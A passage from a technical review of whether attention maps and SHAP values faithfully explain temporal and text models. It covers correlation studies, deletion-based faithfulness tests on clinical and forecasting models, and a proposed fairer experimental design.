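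They also looked for a direct link between attention and Shapley interaction values, which measure the joint effect of two words beyond their separate effects. In a preliminary analysis of selected sentences, raw attention weights correlated only weakly and inconsistently with these values, while the gradients with respect to the weights correlated more strongly. The weak correlation with raw weights supports the view that attention weights and Shapley values describe different things. That is a reason to look at both, but it doesn't justify multiplying them.

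A second method in the same paper measures how sensitive an image classifier is to a concept, such as stripes, at each patch of an image, and multiplies that by the patch's attention weight. In deeper layers, the expected concept usually dominated, such as stripes for zebras. But the spotted areas in one picture of a Dalmatian counted in favour of the prediction, while some of those in another counted against it. Eggen and colleagues say that neither their score nor the original one without attention can serve as ground truth.

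### Whether people decide better with both

The case for combining attention maps with SHAP depends partly on whether it helps people, so even an unfaithful combination might be worth using if it led to better decisions. Stefenon and colleagues say that their map helps with decision-making, but they report no test with users. Eggen and colleagues leave human evaluation for later work.

Experts rated Francis and Darr's merged maps 4.6 out of 5 for clarity and diagnostic utility. In a separate blind study, ten clinicians rated 50 written explanations generated from the maps. Texts from a language model scored 4.6 for fluency, and texts from fixed templates scored 3.8. These ratings suggest that the experts liked the maps and explanations, but they don't show whether anyone diagnosed a patient more accurately. The blind study also compared only two ways of writing the explanations and did not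 test whether two maps work better than one.

High ratings are weak evidence here because people can trust a misleading explanation. Students in a study by Pruthi and colleagues rated manipulated attention maps nearly as trustworthy as ordinary ones, even though the manipulated maps had led them to miss every case of gender bias.

A better study would randomly assign doctors to see a sepsis prediction alone, with SHAP values, with an attention map, or with both. It would count correct decisions separately for patients the model got right and those it got wrong. A second display could easily help when the model is right and hurt when it is wrong, if two charts make a false alarm look better supported than one chart does.

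## Whether agreement between attention and SHAP is evidence of faithfulness

Agreement between an attention map and SHAP values is evidence of faithfulness if the two methods are independent, as with two witnesses who give the same account. People who show the two side by side tend to find agreement reassuring, and if both pick out lactate, they conclude that the sepsis predictor probably relied on it.

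Suppose each method ranks one of 48 hours as the most important and is right 60 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other 47 hours, both pick the right hour in 36 per cent of cases and the same wrong hour in only 0.3 per cent. An hour that both pick is then right about 99 per cent of the time. But if their mistakes are still independent and always fall on the latest hour, they agree on a wrong hour in 16 per cent of cases, and an hour that both pick is right only 69 per cent of the time. If they also make their mistakes on the same patients, an hour that both pick is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as for either method alone.

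### Whether attention weights are Shapley values

Attention and SHAP would agree automatically if they computed the same quantity. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) sets out to prove that they don't, unless every input receives equal attention. The proof defines the payoff of a coalition of inputs as the total attention those inputs give out. The weights each input gives out sum to 1, so adding an input always raises the payoff by 1, and every input has a Shapley value of 1. If some inputs receive more attention than others, the attention they receive can't be their Shapley value.

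Any list of numbers is a list of Shapley values for some payoff, so their argument does not show, as they claim, that no payoff would make attention weights Shapley values. If each coalition in the electricity example is worth the sum of its members' attention weights, the Shapley values are those same weights, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, as in the simplest of Eggen and colleagues' games. This payoff is useless as an explanation because it is unrelated to the forecast. If the payoff is the forecast itself, attention weights are generally not Shapley values, for the simpler reason that they sum to 1 whatever the forecast is.

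Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also argue that attention flow, the variant of rollout that treats attention weights as pipe capacities, does produce Shapley values if the inputs are all in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow. Their proof assumes that blocking one input doesn't change the flow through the others. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*. Two tokens can each send a flow of 0.5 to a third token, which can pass on only 0.5. Either token alone delivers 0.5, and so do both together. Their Shapley values are therefore 0.25 each, but an algorithm that maximises the flow could assign all 0.5 to one of them.

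Metzger and colleagues repair the result by computing the flow separately for each token and defining a coalition's payoff as the sum of these flows. In the counterexample, each token now gets 0.5, and the total is twice what the network can carry. They acknowledge that this makes the connection to Shapley values "trivial", and the construction is the same as adding up attention weights. All these payoffs ignore the value vectors, so a measurement with a value of 0 could still get a high score. There is therefore no reason to expect two sets of Shapley values to agree unless they use the same payoff.

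### Why the scores overlap

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derive what attention, gradients and LIME each measure in a text classifier with one attention layer and no residual connection or feed-forward network. For a single head, let $\alpha_t$ be the attention weight on word $t$, $v_t$ its value, $w$ the weights of the output layer, $o$ the head's output and $d$ the length of a key. The gradient with respect to the word's input vector is

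$$\alpha_t\Big[W_v^\top w^\top+\frac{w\,(v_t-o)}{\sqrt d}\,W_k^\top q\Big]$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, and $q$ is the query of the classification token. The first term in the bracket is the effect of changing the word's value, and the second is the effect of changing how much attention the word attracts. For long texts without repeated words, the LIME score is approximately

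$$\tfrac32\,\big(\alpha_t\,w v_t-\alpha^\circ_t\,w v^\circ_t\big)$$

where the circles mark the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's place. Lopardo and colleagues do not derive SHAP values, but with fixed attention weights and absent values set to zero, those would be $\alpha_t\,wv_t$.

The attention weight is a factor in all these scores, as it is in the model's own computation, so some correlation between them is built in. When attention and SHAP rank the words in the same order, the values and the output layer didn't vary enough to change the ranking. This is useful to know about the attention map, but it assumes that the SHAP values are right and doesn't test them.

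In one review, every method Lopardo and colleagues tried gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input showed that the word counted against a positive rating. Only the attention weights ranked "popular" first. The researchers' formulas may not hold for deeper models, in which information can also bypass the attention layer.

### Whether one score per input is enough

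SHAP may also be poorly suited to Transformers. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single score per input suits additive models, in which each input adds a fixed amount to the output. It proves that a Transformer without position vectors can't represent such a model for texts of varying length, apart from trivial cases. In the proof, the model receives the same word once, then twice, and so on. An additive model's output would change with each repetition, but attention takes a weighted average, and the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are.

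They also trained ordinary Transformers, with position vectors, on artificial texts in which each "perfect" added 1.5 to the correct score. The models' outputs barely changed when the word was repeated more times. SHAP gave each "perfect" too much credit in short texts and too little in long ones. For a simple fully connected network, SHAP gave each "perfect" a credit close to 1.5.

SHAP failed to recover the rule behind the data here, but it may still have been faithful to the model. If a model outputs 6 for a word repeated any number of times and 0 for an empty text, SHAP should give each copy 3 when there are two copies and 0.5 when there are twelve. The proof doesn't cover a sepsis predictor that always reads 48 hours of data, because such a model could weight each hour by 1/48 and multiply the average by 48 to get a sum. But the problem returns when SHAP masks some of the hours, because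 the softmax then averages over fewer of them.

A better-supported complaint is that SHAP values do not predict the effect of removing an input. In the electricity example with masking, the first measurement has a Shapley value of −1.20, which suggests that removing it would raise the output from 0.9 to 2.1, but removing it raises the output to 3.0.

Leemann and colleagues propose a model, SLALOM, that gives each input an importance score, which a softmax turns into a weight, and a value score. The weights and values in the electricity example already have this form. On film reviews, the value scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the word scores of a simple word-counting classifier, compared with 0.34 for the importance scores. An attention map and a list of SHAP values can therefore differ without either being wrong, because a word can score high on one and low on the other.

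They also derive how fast the output changes as one fades in input $i$, at the point where every input is fully present. If $F$ is the output, the rate is

$$\alpha_i\,(v_i-F)$$

This is also the gradient with respect to the input's score before the softmax, which for the three measurements was −0.63, 0.82 and −0.19. Attention and this kind of attribution rank the inputs alike only if the distances between the values and the output don't change the order given by the weights. Leemann and colleagues then drop $F$ and rank inputs by $\alpha_i v_i$, because $F$ is the same for every input. This is a mistake, since $F$ is multiplied by a different weight for each input. Dropping $F$ here would change the first measurement's attribution from −0.63 to 0.

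### How often the methods agree

Jain and Wallace found weak correlations between attention and gradients in recurrent models. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to a Transformer and to five attribution methods, including Grad-SHAP (a version of SHAP based on integrated gradients) and Deep-SHAP (a version based on DeepLIFT). DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on an input with its activity on a baseline input. The study used attention rollout for DistilBERT and raw attention weights for a BiLSTM, and explained 500 test examples per dataset for each of three training runs. The table shows the average Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings.

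| Dataset | DistilBERT: attention and Grad-SHAP | DistilBERT: attention and Deep-SHAP | DistilBERT: the two SHAP versions | BiLSTM: the two SHAP versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Film review sentences | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Question pairs | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

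Attention agreed poorly with both versions of SHAP, but the two versions agreed even less with each other. On all five datasets, Deep-SHAP's ranking was closer to attention's than to Grad-SHAP's. Anyone who rejected the attention map for disagreeing with Deep-SHAP would have to reject Grad-SHAP too. Both versions approximate Shapley values, so the exact values might agree better with attention, but few people who run SHAP on a Transformer compute them.

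Methods that are computed in similar ways agreed best on DistilBERT. Grad-SHAP's correlation with integrated gradients was 0.39 to 0.55, and Deep-SHAP's correlation with DeepLIFT was 0.45 to 0.60. Attention flow, which is supposed to produce Shapley values, had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.23 with Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP.

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its rank correlation with attribution methods. They argue that the attribution methods don't agree with each other, so none is an obvious standard. They also doubt that a prediction has one ideal ranking of words. When two sentences contradict each other, for example, it may be impossible to say which of two clashing words matters more. Rankings can also differ when heat maps look alike. In one sentence, nearly every method highlighted "technically", but the average correlation between the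 methods was 0.01.

That last example also weakens the evidence for disagreement, because two methods can have a correlation near zero and still agree on the word a reader would notice. When two methods rarely highlight the same hour, the few matches may still be quite informative, as long as the methods have different weaknesses.

Their alternative is to try several methods and have people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the task. That tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, and it would favour a method that hid a fault in the model.

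### Agreement in a sepsis predictor

*Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (2026) compares SHAP with attention on a model that combines convolutions with a Transformer. The two methods agreed most on heart rate, mean arterial pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate. They partly disagreed on glucose, white cell count, respiratory rate and temperature. The researchers take the agreement as support for the model's physiological plausibility, but warn that attention weights aren't causal evidence.

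The paper suggests that SHAP favours laboratory results because they directly affect the risk score, while attention favours vital signs because hospitals record them more often. This is a reasonable guess, but the paper doesn't test it. It also doesn't report a correlation between the SHAP and attention rankings. Its figures of 0.91 for SHAP and 0.88 for attention measure how stable each method is across different splits of the data, and a method with a consistent bias would also be stable.

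The dataset has 40 variables, and two random lists of six would share about one. SHAP's most influential variables across the models were the four on which the methods agreed, plus glucose and white cell count, so an overlap of four out of six looks impressive. But the table of attention scores has only six entries, and they already sum to 1:

| Variable | Attention score |
|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.214 |
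| Mean arterial pressure | 0.196 |
| Oxygen saturation | 0.181 |
| Lactate | 0.167 |
| Respiratory rate | 0.142 |
| Temperature | 0.100 |

The scores for six variables account for all the attention, leaving nothing for the other 34, including glucose and white cell count. Softmax weights can't be exactly zero, so the researchers apparently rescaled the scores over a selection of six. If they selected variables that doctors already associate with sepsis, the selection itself would produce some of the overlap with SHAP. Lactate's score is also what it would get if all six received equal attention, so it is hard to say that lactate stands out in the attention map.

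A more serious difficulty is that the model, as described, has no attention weights for individual variables. It divides the 48 hours into 12 four-hour patches and turns each patch into one vector. Adding the classification token gives 13 positions, so each attention map is a 13 × 13 matrix. Every patch contains information from all the variables, which the convolutions may already have mixed. But the explanation of the attention scores treats each token as a single clinical variable. The two descriptions can't both be true of the same attention layer. If the description of the patches is right, the scores in the table can't have come directly from the attention maps, and their agreement with SHAP is not evidence about those maps.

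Even if the scores are valid, the Transformer part of the model seems to contribute little. Removing it lowered the F1 score from 0.454 to 0.442, which is within the full model's confidence interval of 0.435 to 0.475.

### Disagreement in a model of pedestrian flow

Nakayama, Kanamori and Yan (2026), in *Ring-based Spatial Transformer*, found a conflict between attention and SHAP. Their model predicts the number of walking trips around 100 railway stations in Tokyo. Like a temporal model, it reads an ordered sequence, in this case eight rings at increasing distances from the station. Each ring has 15 inputs, which give the floor area of different kinds of buildings.

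Attention ranked the innermost ring first, with a weight of 0.155, where equal attention would give 0.125. SHAP's top-ranked input was shops and other commercial buildings 700 to 800 metres away, and only one of its top 20 inputs came from the innermost ring. Nakayama and colleagues do not settle why the two methods disagree, but they consider SHAP more reliable for measuring contributions because of the axioms behind Shapley values. They use the SHAP results to question whether cities should concentrate development next to stations.

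SHAP is the sensible default for this question because it is at least designed to measure contributions to the output. But its axioms only govern how to divide the credit. They don't ensure that the SHAP estimates are accurate or that the attention scores are inaccurate for what they measure. The comparison is also uneven, because attention has one score per ring, averaged over all 100 stations, while SHAP has 15 scores per ring, averaged over 20 stations. A ring with 15 modest contributions could matter more than a ring with one large contribution, and counting entries in the top 20 would not show this.

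The mixing of information between rings might explain the conflict. The attention weights come from the last of three layers, and by then the innermost ring's vector may contain a lot of information about the outer rings. Shuffling the innermost ring's floor areas among the stations would show whether the model's predictions depend on them.

The policy conclusion is less well supported than the choice between the methods. Over 30 training runs, the model accounted for an average of only 15 per cent of the variance at stations it had not seen. Nakayama and colleagues explained the best run, which reached 83.5 per cent. They call their findings exploratory. A perfectly faithful explanation of that one model could still be of little help in understanding how people walk in Tokyo.

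### When both methods share an error

Adding 10 to every value in the electricity example distorted gradient-weighted attention, and it can also make attention and SHAP agree on a misleading answer. The output becomes 10.9. The SHAP values below assume that attention weights are fixed and absent values are set to zero.

| Measurement | Attention weight | Value | SHAP value | Actual effect of its presence |
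|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 10 | 7.0 | −2.1 |
| Second | 0.2 | 15 | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| Third | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

The last column compares the output with each measurement included to the output when it is masked and the other weights are rescaled. Attention and SHAP rank the three measurements in the same order, and SHAP gives the first one most of the credit for the high output, even though the output would be higher without it. The two methods agree because both depend on the attention weight, and because a baseline of zero credits each measurement with its share of the constant 10. With the average value as the baseline, the SHAP values are −0.93, 0.73 and −0.23, and the two methods no longer agree.

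Data preparation can also cause a shared error. The sepsis researchers filled gaps by carrying the last reading forward. If a nurse measured lactate at hour 27 and not again until hour 35, both methods might highlight hour 31, when nobody measured it. The model did receive a number for that hour, so neither method has malfunctioned, but a doctor would look for an event that never happened.

Agreement is better evidence of faithfulness when the methods have less in common. A match between raw attention and a SHAP method that uses realistic replacements counts for more than a match between gradient-weighted attention and Grad-SHAP, which both rely on gradients. Agreement is also better evidence when the shared answer is surprising. In a load forecast, agreement on the latest hour is weak evidence because many methods would pick that hour, even a fixed rule that ignored the model.

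A conflict between attention and SHAP shows only that the attention ranking isn't the ranking of contributions as that version of SHAP defines them. It doesn't show which of the two is unfaithful, or whether either is. A sensible first check is to repeat the SHAP computation with another baseline and a new random sample. If the SHAP rankings differ from each other as much as they differ from attention, the conflict is no reason to distrust the attention map in particular.

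If SHAP is stable, the next step is to change the disputed input. A developer could vary a patient's lactate within a realistic range, first alone and then together with any readings that carry the same information. If the predicted risk doesn't change in either case, the model probably isn't sensitive to lactate for that patient, even if attention and SHAP both rank it first.

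## How the methods score in faithfulness tests on temporal models

Comparing attention with SHAP cannot show which is faithful, so researchers also run deletion tests on each method separately. Most of the tests described so far used text. There are fewer results for temporal models, and none of the studies below tests a map that multiplies attention by SHAP.

### Gradient-weighted attention and SHAP on hospital records

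Fan and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using MIMIC-IV, a large public database of hospital records. They trained models to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Each task had three models: StageNet, a recurrent network; StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet; and a Transformer. Six of the nine model-task pairs therefore have attention.

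Fan and colleagues explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples with six methods and compared the results with random scores. Gradient-weighted attention works only on the six pairs with attention. The table shows how often each method in the first column beat the others on comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency).

| Method | Beat gradient-weighted attention | Beat integrated gradients | Beat SHAP | Beat random scores |
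|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | – | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 of 6 | – | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP (KernelSHAP) | 1 of 6 | 2 of 9 | – | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | 0 of 6 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 1 of 6 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 1 of 6 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

SHAP beat random scores on every pair, so it found inputs that mattered. DeepLIFT lost to random scores three times, each time on a model with attention. Fan and colleagues suspect the cause is self-repair, in which the softmax moves weight to other inputs and hides the effect of a change. GIM corrects for self-repair but still lost to random scores twice, and the researchers suggest it may need much larger Transformers.

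SHAP was also slow. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality data would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Judging by the speed ratios they report, gradient-weighted attention would need about three hours. They call SHAP computationally infeasible and recommend against it. That seems too strong, because 300 hours is less than eight seconds per patient, a short wait for a doctor asking about one alarm. The running time matters more to someone auditing a model across a whole population, but versions that group inputs, such as WindowSHAP, might reduce it.

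Six pairs are too few to draw firm conclusions. If two methods were equally good, a given method would still win at least five of six pairs about 11 per cent of the time, and at least four about 34 per cent of the time. The pairs also share patients, so they are not fully independent. The advantage over SHAP is therefore suggestive. The advantage over integrated gradients could easily be chance, and Fan and colleagues themselves describe the two methods as comparably faithful.

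Some of the models predicted poorly. The Transformer predicted length of stay with 24 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 to 59 per cent for the other two models. Fan and colleagues say this is the only case where gradient-weighted attention did not do well, and they blame the model's training. But the method did worse than integrated gradients on two pairs, so there must be at least one other exception. Poor training is also a weak reason, because a faithful method should explain a bad model as accurately as a good one. All three models had F1 scores below 0.17 on ketoacidosis, so most of the explanations there are probably for predictions that a patient did not have the condition.

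Methods with different strengths can get the same combined score. A comprehensiveness of 0.30 with a sufficiency of 0.40 gives 0.18, and so does 0.20 with 0.10. The first method finds inputs whose removal changes the prediction substantially, while the second finds inputs that are nearly enough on their own to reproduce it. Counting wins also ignores the size of the margin.

Fan and colleagues conclude that attention is an efficient and faithful tool "when leveraged properly", but they did not test raw attention or the gradients without the attention weights. In Barkan and colleagues' text experiments, the gradients alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement over raw attention. Fan and colleagues' results support one attribution method that uses attention, but they provide little evidence about the heat maps that people usually look at.

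Raw attention did badly in one setting of *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026), which covers models that recommend items from a person's history. Faithfulness scores near −1 are good, and positive scores mean that the ranking points the wrong way. On KuaiRand, a dataset of video viewing, tracing attention weights scored +0.930 for a plain Transformer and −0.746 for another Transformer, BERT4Rec. Grad-SAM, a form of gradient-weighted attention, did better than raw attention in every setting, and a gradient-based version of SHAP also scored below −0.8 on KuaiRand.

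Grad-SAM's score for the plain Transformer weakened to −0.308 when the histories were longer. The benchmark attributes this to attention weights becoming nearly equal, and reports worse results for histories of more than 300 items. A load forecaster that reads a month of hourly data exceeds that length, while a sepsis predictor that reads 48 hours of data is well below it.

### Forecasters with attention maps

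There is less evidence on forecasting. In *NVExplain* (2026), integrated gradients had a pass rate of 76.1 per cent on one dataset, ILI, higher than attention or TimeSHAP. *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* (Delibasoglu and Heintz, 2025) compares attention with ShapTime, a version of SHAP for forecasting. Its forecaster, CrossScaleNet, processes a series at several levels of detail and uses attention at all but one of them.

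The first test used eight artificial datasets in which the past steps that mattered were known. In one, the target depended on values from 71 to 77 steps earlier. The attention maps were judged by eye. CrossScaleNet's map highlighted roughly the right steps, though not always the exact ones. PatchTST's map was rougher, and iTransformer's did not show the right steps at all.

On air pollution data from Beijing, only CrossScaleNet's attention map looked similar to ShapTime's output. Delibasoglu and Heintz take this as support for the map, but they never ran a deletion test on ShapTime, so they did not show that it was a good standard. They did run one on the three forecasters' attention maps. The table shows comprehensiveness (higher is better) on the pollution data.

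| Share of time steps removed | CrossScaleNet | PatchTST | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.076 |
| 20% | 0.366 | 0.157 | 0.104 |
| 50% | 0.432 | 0.519 | 0.175 |

CrossScaleNet's map seems to find a few important steps quickly, and the next tenth of the steps adds nothing. But each column explains a different model, and CrossScaleNet may simply be more sensitive to missing data. Delibasoglu and Heintz don't report results for random rankings, which would have shown whether it is. The level of detail without attention also feeds directly into the forecast, so the map cannot show that level's influence.

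### The right hour but the wrong variable

In tests with planted signals, Ismail and colleagues found that a map can highlight the right time step but the wrong variable. They attributed this to methods that treat time and variables as one undivided set of inputs. Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, first scores each time step and then scores the variables within it. They report that this improved the maps substantially.

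Later results on hospital data are less impressive. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, tested rescaling on five models. When they replaced the top-ranked readings with the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable, rescaling raised comprehensiveness 0.003 to 0.013 above that of integrated gradients. When they used the variable's median instead, rescaling made almost no difference. These scores can't show whether rescaling found the right variable, because nobody knows which variables drove the models. In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues still cited the problem that rescaling was meant to fix as a weakness of gradient methods.

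Attention maps over time avoid this mistake only because they don't score individual variables. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026), which tests explanations of how long an engine will last, assigns each time step's attention weight to every sensor. This puts attention at a disadvantage in a test that deletes single readings, because the choice among sensors at each time step is arbitrary.

### Attention, TimeSHAP and learned concepts

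Yeo and colleagues mainly tested their own explanation method, which uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a few entries in a large dictionary. Their dictionary has 1,280 entries, each with a small set of variables and up to four time windows. For example, one entry responds when two blood measures of kidney function rise and urine output falls. Another small network then selects the entries that drive each patient's prediction.

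The five models used 48 hours of intensive-care data from MIMIC-IV and its predecessor, MIMIC-III, to predict death, readmission and long stays. Yeo and colleagues removed the top-ranked readings in three ways and averaged the change in the prediction over removals of 10 to 50 per cent. The table shows the results for a standard Transformer and for STraTS, a Transformer designed for irregular readings; higher scores are better.

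| Method | Transformer: nearest reading | Transformer: median | Transformer: deleted | STraTS: nearest reading | STraTS: median | STraTS: deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.053 | 0.085 | 0.191 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.067 | 0.106 | 0.095 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.009 | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.087 | 0.036 |
| Learned concepts | 0.086 | 0.092 | 0.197 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
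| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.009 |

Yeo and colleagues scored raw attention on four of the models, and it did surprisingly well against TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP. It beat TimeSHAP on all four when they deleted readings, on three when they replaced them with the nearest reading, and on two when they replaced them with the median. These results are compatible with SHAP's good results in Fan and colleagues' benchmark, because TimeSHAP is a different version and Yeo and colleagues had to adapt it to sparse, irregular records.

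Whether attention or integrated gradients scored better depended even more on how readings were removed. Attention scored better on three of four models when readings were deleted, but on none when they were replaced with the median. One likely reason is that Yeo and colleagues had used the median as the baseline for integrated gradients, after finding that it gave better scores, so the median test makes nearly the same comparison as integrated gradients does. Deleting a reading also frees up the attention it had received, which favours a ranking by attention weight.

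Yeo and colleagues emphasise the nearest-reading test, in which their concepts came first on four of five models. The concepts came first on two models in the deletion test and on only one in the median test. Yeo and colleagues also trained the selecting network to choose concepts that preserve the prediction when kept and change it when dropped, which is close to what the test measures. When they ranked concepts by activity instead, the Transformer's score in the nearest-reading test fell from 0.086 to 0.037.

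A language model wrote the concepts' labels, and four clinicians gave them average ratings of 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. These ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The concepts may still be useful, because "kidney injury with low urine output" is easier to discuss than 30 bright cells.

### Different ways of removing an input

Which method scores best can depend on how the test removes inputs. In the electricity example, attention ranks the three measurements correctly if the test masks each in turn and lets the other weights grow. If the test instead keeps the weights fixed and sets each value to zero, attention ranks a measurement that has no effect first.

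Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, call these two tests dynamic routing and fixed routing, and propose running both. The fixed-routing test measures the effect of an input's content, while the dynamic test also includes the effect of attention shifting to other inputs. A hospital that wants to know what its model would predict without a lactate reading needs the dynamic test, because the deployed model would recompute its attention.

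Removal can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much this matters for seven language models. They kept the 20 per cent of words that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts. They counted how often the kept words preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size, and treated a rate above 55 per cent as evidence of faithfulness.

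Changing the removal method moved attention across that threshold in 5 of 28 combinations of model and task. The most extreme case was a Llama model judging whether one sentence followed from another, where attention won 86.4 per cent of comparisons with deletion but only 42.6 per cent with replacement. Gradients won about 83 per cent with both. On long film reviews, the same model's attention did better with replacement, winning 91.8 per cent of comparisons against 71.3 per cent with deletion. Attention stayed on the same side of the threshold in the other 23 combinations, so a single removal method is often adequate, but one cannot tell in advance when it will be.

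Comparing explanations with random sets of words was just as important. When words were deleted, 18 of 56 explanations did worse than random words, mostly because gradients had highlighted words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. A raw comprehensiveness score would not show this, since removing almost any words can damage a prediction. These were all text models, but Yeo and colleagues found a similar dependence on the removal method in hospital data.

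### Different amounts of remaining information

Huang and Chan found another source of unfairness in "soft" tests, which keep each input with a probability equal to its score. Attention weights over 48 hours sum to 1, so using them directly would keep only one hour on average. A method whose scores average 0.5 would keep 24 hours on average and would probably preserve the prediction better, even if it ranked the hours less accurately.

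Their solution raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ inputs:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

The paper repeats the test for different values of $\pi$. On two language models, its method, which combines attention with gradients, did well when the test removed important words, but no method dominated when the test kept them.

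The correction is incomplete because two explanations that differ only in scale would still get different results. Suppose one method gives three hours scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them half those scores. With a target mean of 0.3, the second set stays at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, but the first becomes about 0.55, 0.26 and 0.09. Rescaling each method's scores to the same maximum beforehand would fix this. Tests that remove the top 10 per cent for every method avoid the problem, although they ignore the size of the scores.

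### Allowing only removals the model has trained on

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, go further and build the removal method into the definition of faithfulness. Their definition has two conditions. Agreement means that the scores predict how the output changes when one intervenes. If $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change, $\hat\Delta\ell$ the predicted one and $\xi$ the tolerance, then

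$$|\Delta\ell-\hat\Delta\ell|\le\xi$$

An intervention is valid if it alters the input in a way the model was trained to handle. Blanking out hours would not be valid for an ordinary sepsis predictor. It would be valid for SHAPformer, the forecaster that came closest to the known importances in Hertel and colleagues' artificial data, because SHAPformer was trained with hidden inputs.

Agreement is a stricter requirement than a good ranking. Raw attention weights don't predict the size of any change, and even Shapley values can differ from the actual effect of removing an input, as in the electricity example.

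Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which builds language models that satisfy these conditions, so the company benefits from a standard that ordinary models cannot meet. The validity condition also treats being accurate and being checkable as one matter, but an explanation of an ordinary model might be accurate even if nobody has a sound way to check it. The condition still makes sense as a rule for designing tests, because a model's reaction to an input it never learned to handle is hard to interpret.

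### A fairer comparison

A fair experiment could use a sepsis predictor, a load forecaster and a model trained on an artificial series with a planted signal. The experimenters would train each model twice, once with random hours hidden and once without. They would also retrain each model with equal attention weights. If a model's accuracy barely changed, they would report its results separately, because its attention map could explain little about its predictions.

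Attention gives one score per hour, so every method should rank hours. For SHAP, this means treating each hour as a single input from the start, because adding up separate scores for lactate and heart rate could cancel real effects. The experiment would need several controls besides the four maps in dispute:

| Map | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Raw attention | Tests the usual heat map |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Tests the corrected map |
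| Gradients of the attention weights alone | Shows whether the weights add anything to the gradients |
| SHAP | Tests attribution without attention |
| SHAP × attention | Tests the combined map |
| SHAP × attention shuffled among the hours | Shows whether the product needs the real weights |
| Latest hours first | Shows what a rule that ignores the model would score |
| Random order | Shows how much damage any removal does |

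The experimenters would remove the top 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent of hours, the same shares as in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, and then run a second test that keeps only those hours. They would compare each result with those for 50 random sets of hours of the same size. In the models trained with hidden hours, they would remove hours by masking them. In the ordinary models, they would substitute readings from the same patient or a similar one. They would also compute SHAP values with each way of removing hours and test them with the others, so that SHAP didn't score higher just because its baseline matched the test.

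Studies should report comprehensiveness and sufficiency separately, with the size of each difference and its uncertainty across patients and at least five training runs. They should use enough model evaluations for SHAP's ranking to stabilize, and report the computing time. Adding a little noise to the inputs and recomputing the maps, as the engine study does, would show whether any of them are too unstable to use.

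Experimenters should choose the main comparison before seeing the results. For a combined map, that comparison is the product of attention and SHAP against SHAP alone. If the product does no better, or if shuffled attention does equally well, there is no reason to multiply by attention. If raw attention scores best only when masking lets the other weights grow, its map may reflect how the model redistributes attention rather than what each hour's readings contributed. Two maps shown side by side do not form a single ranking, so deletion tests cannot evaluate them together. That would require a trial with doctors or engineers.
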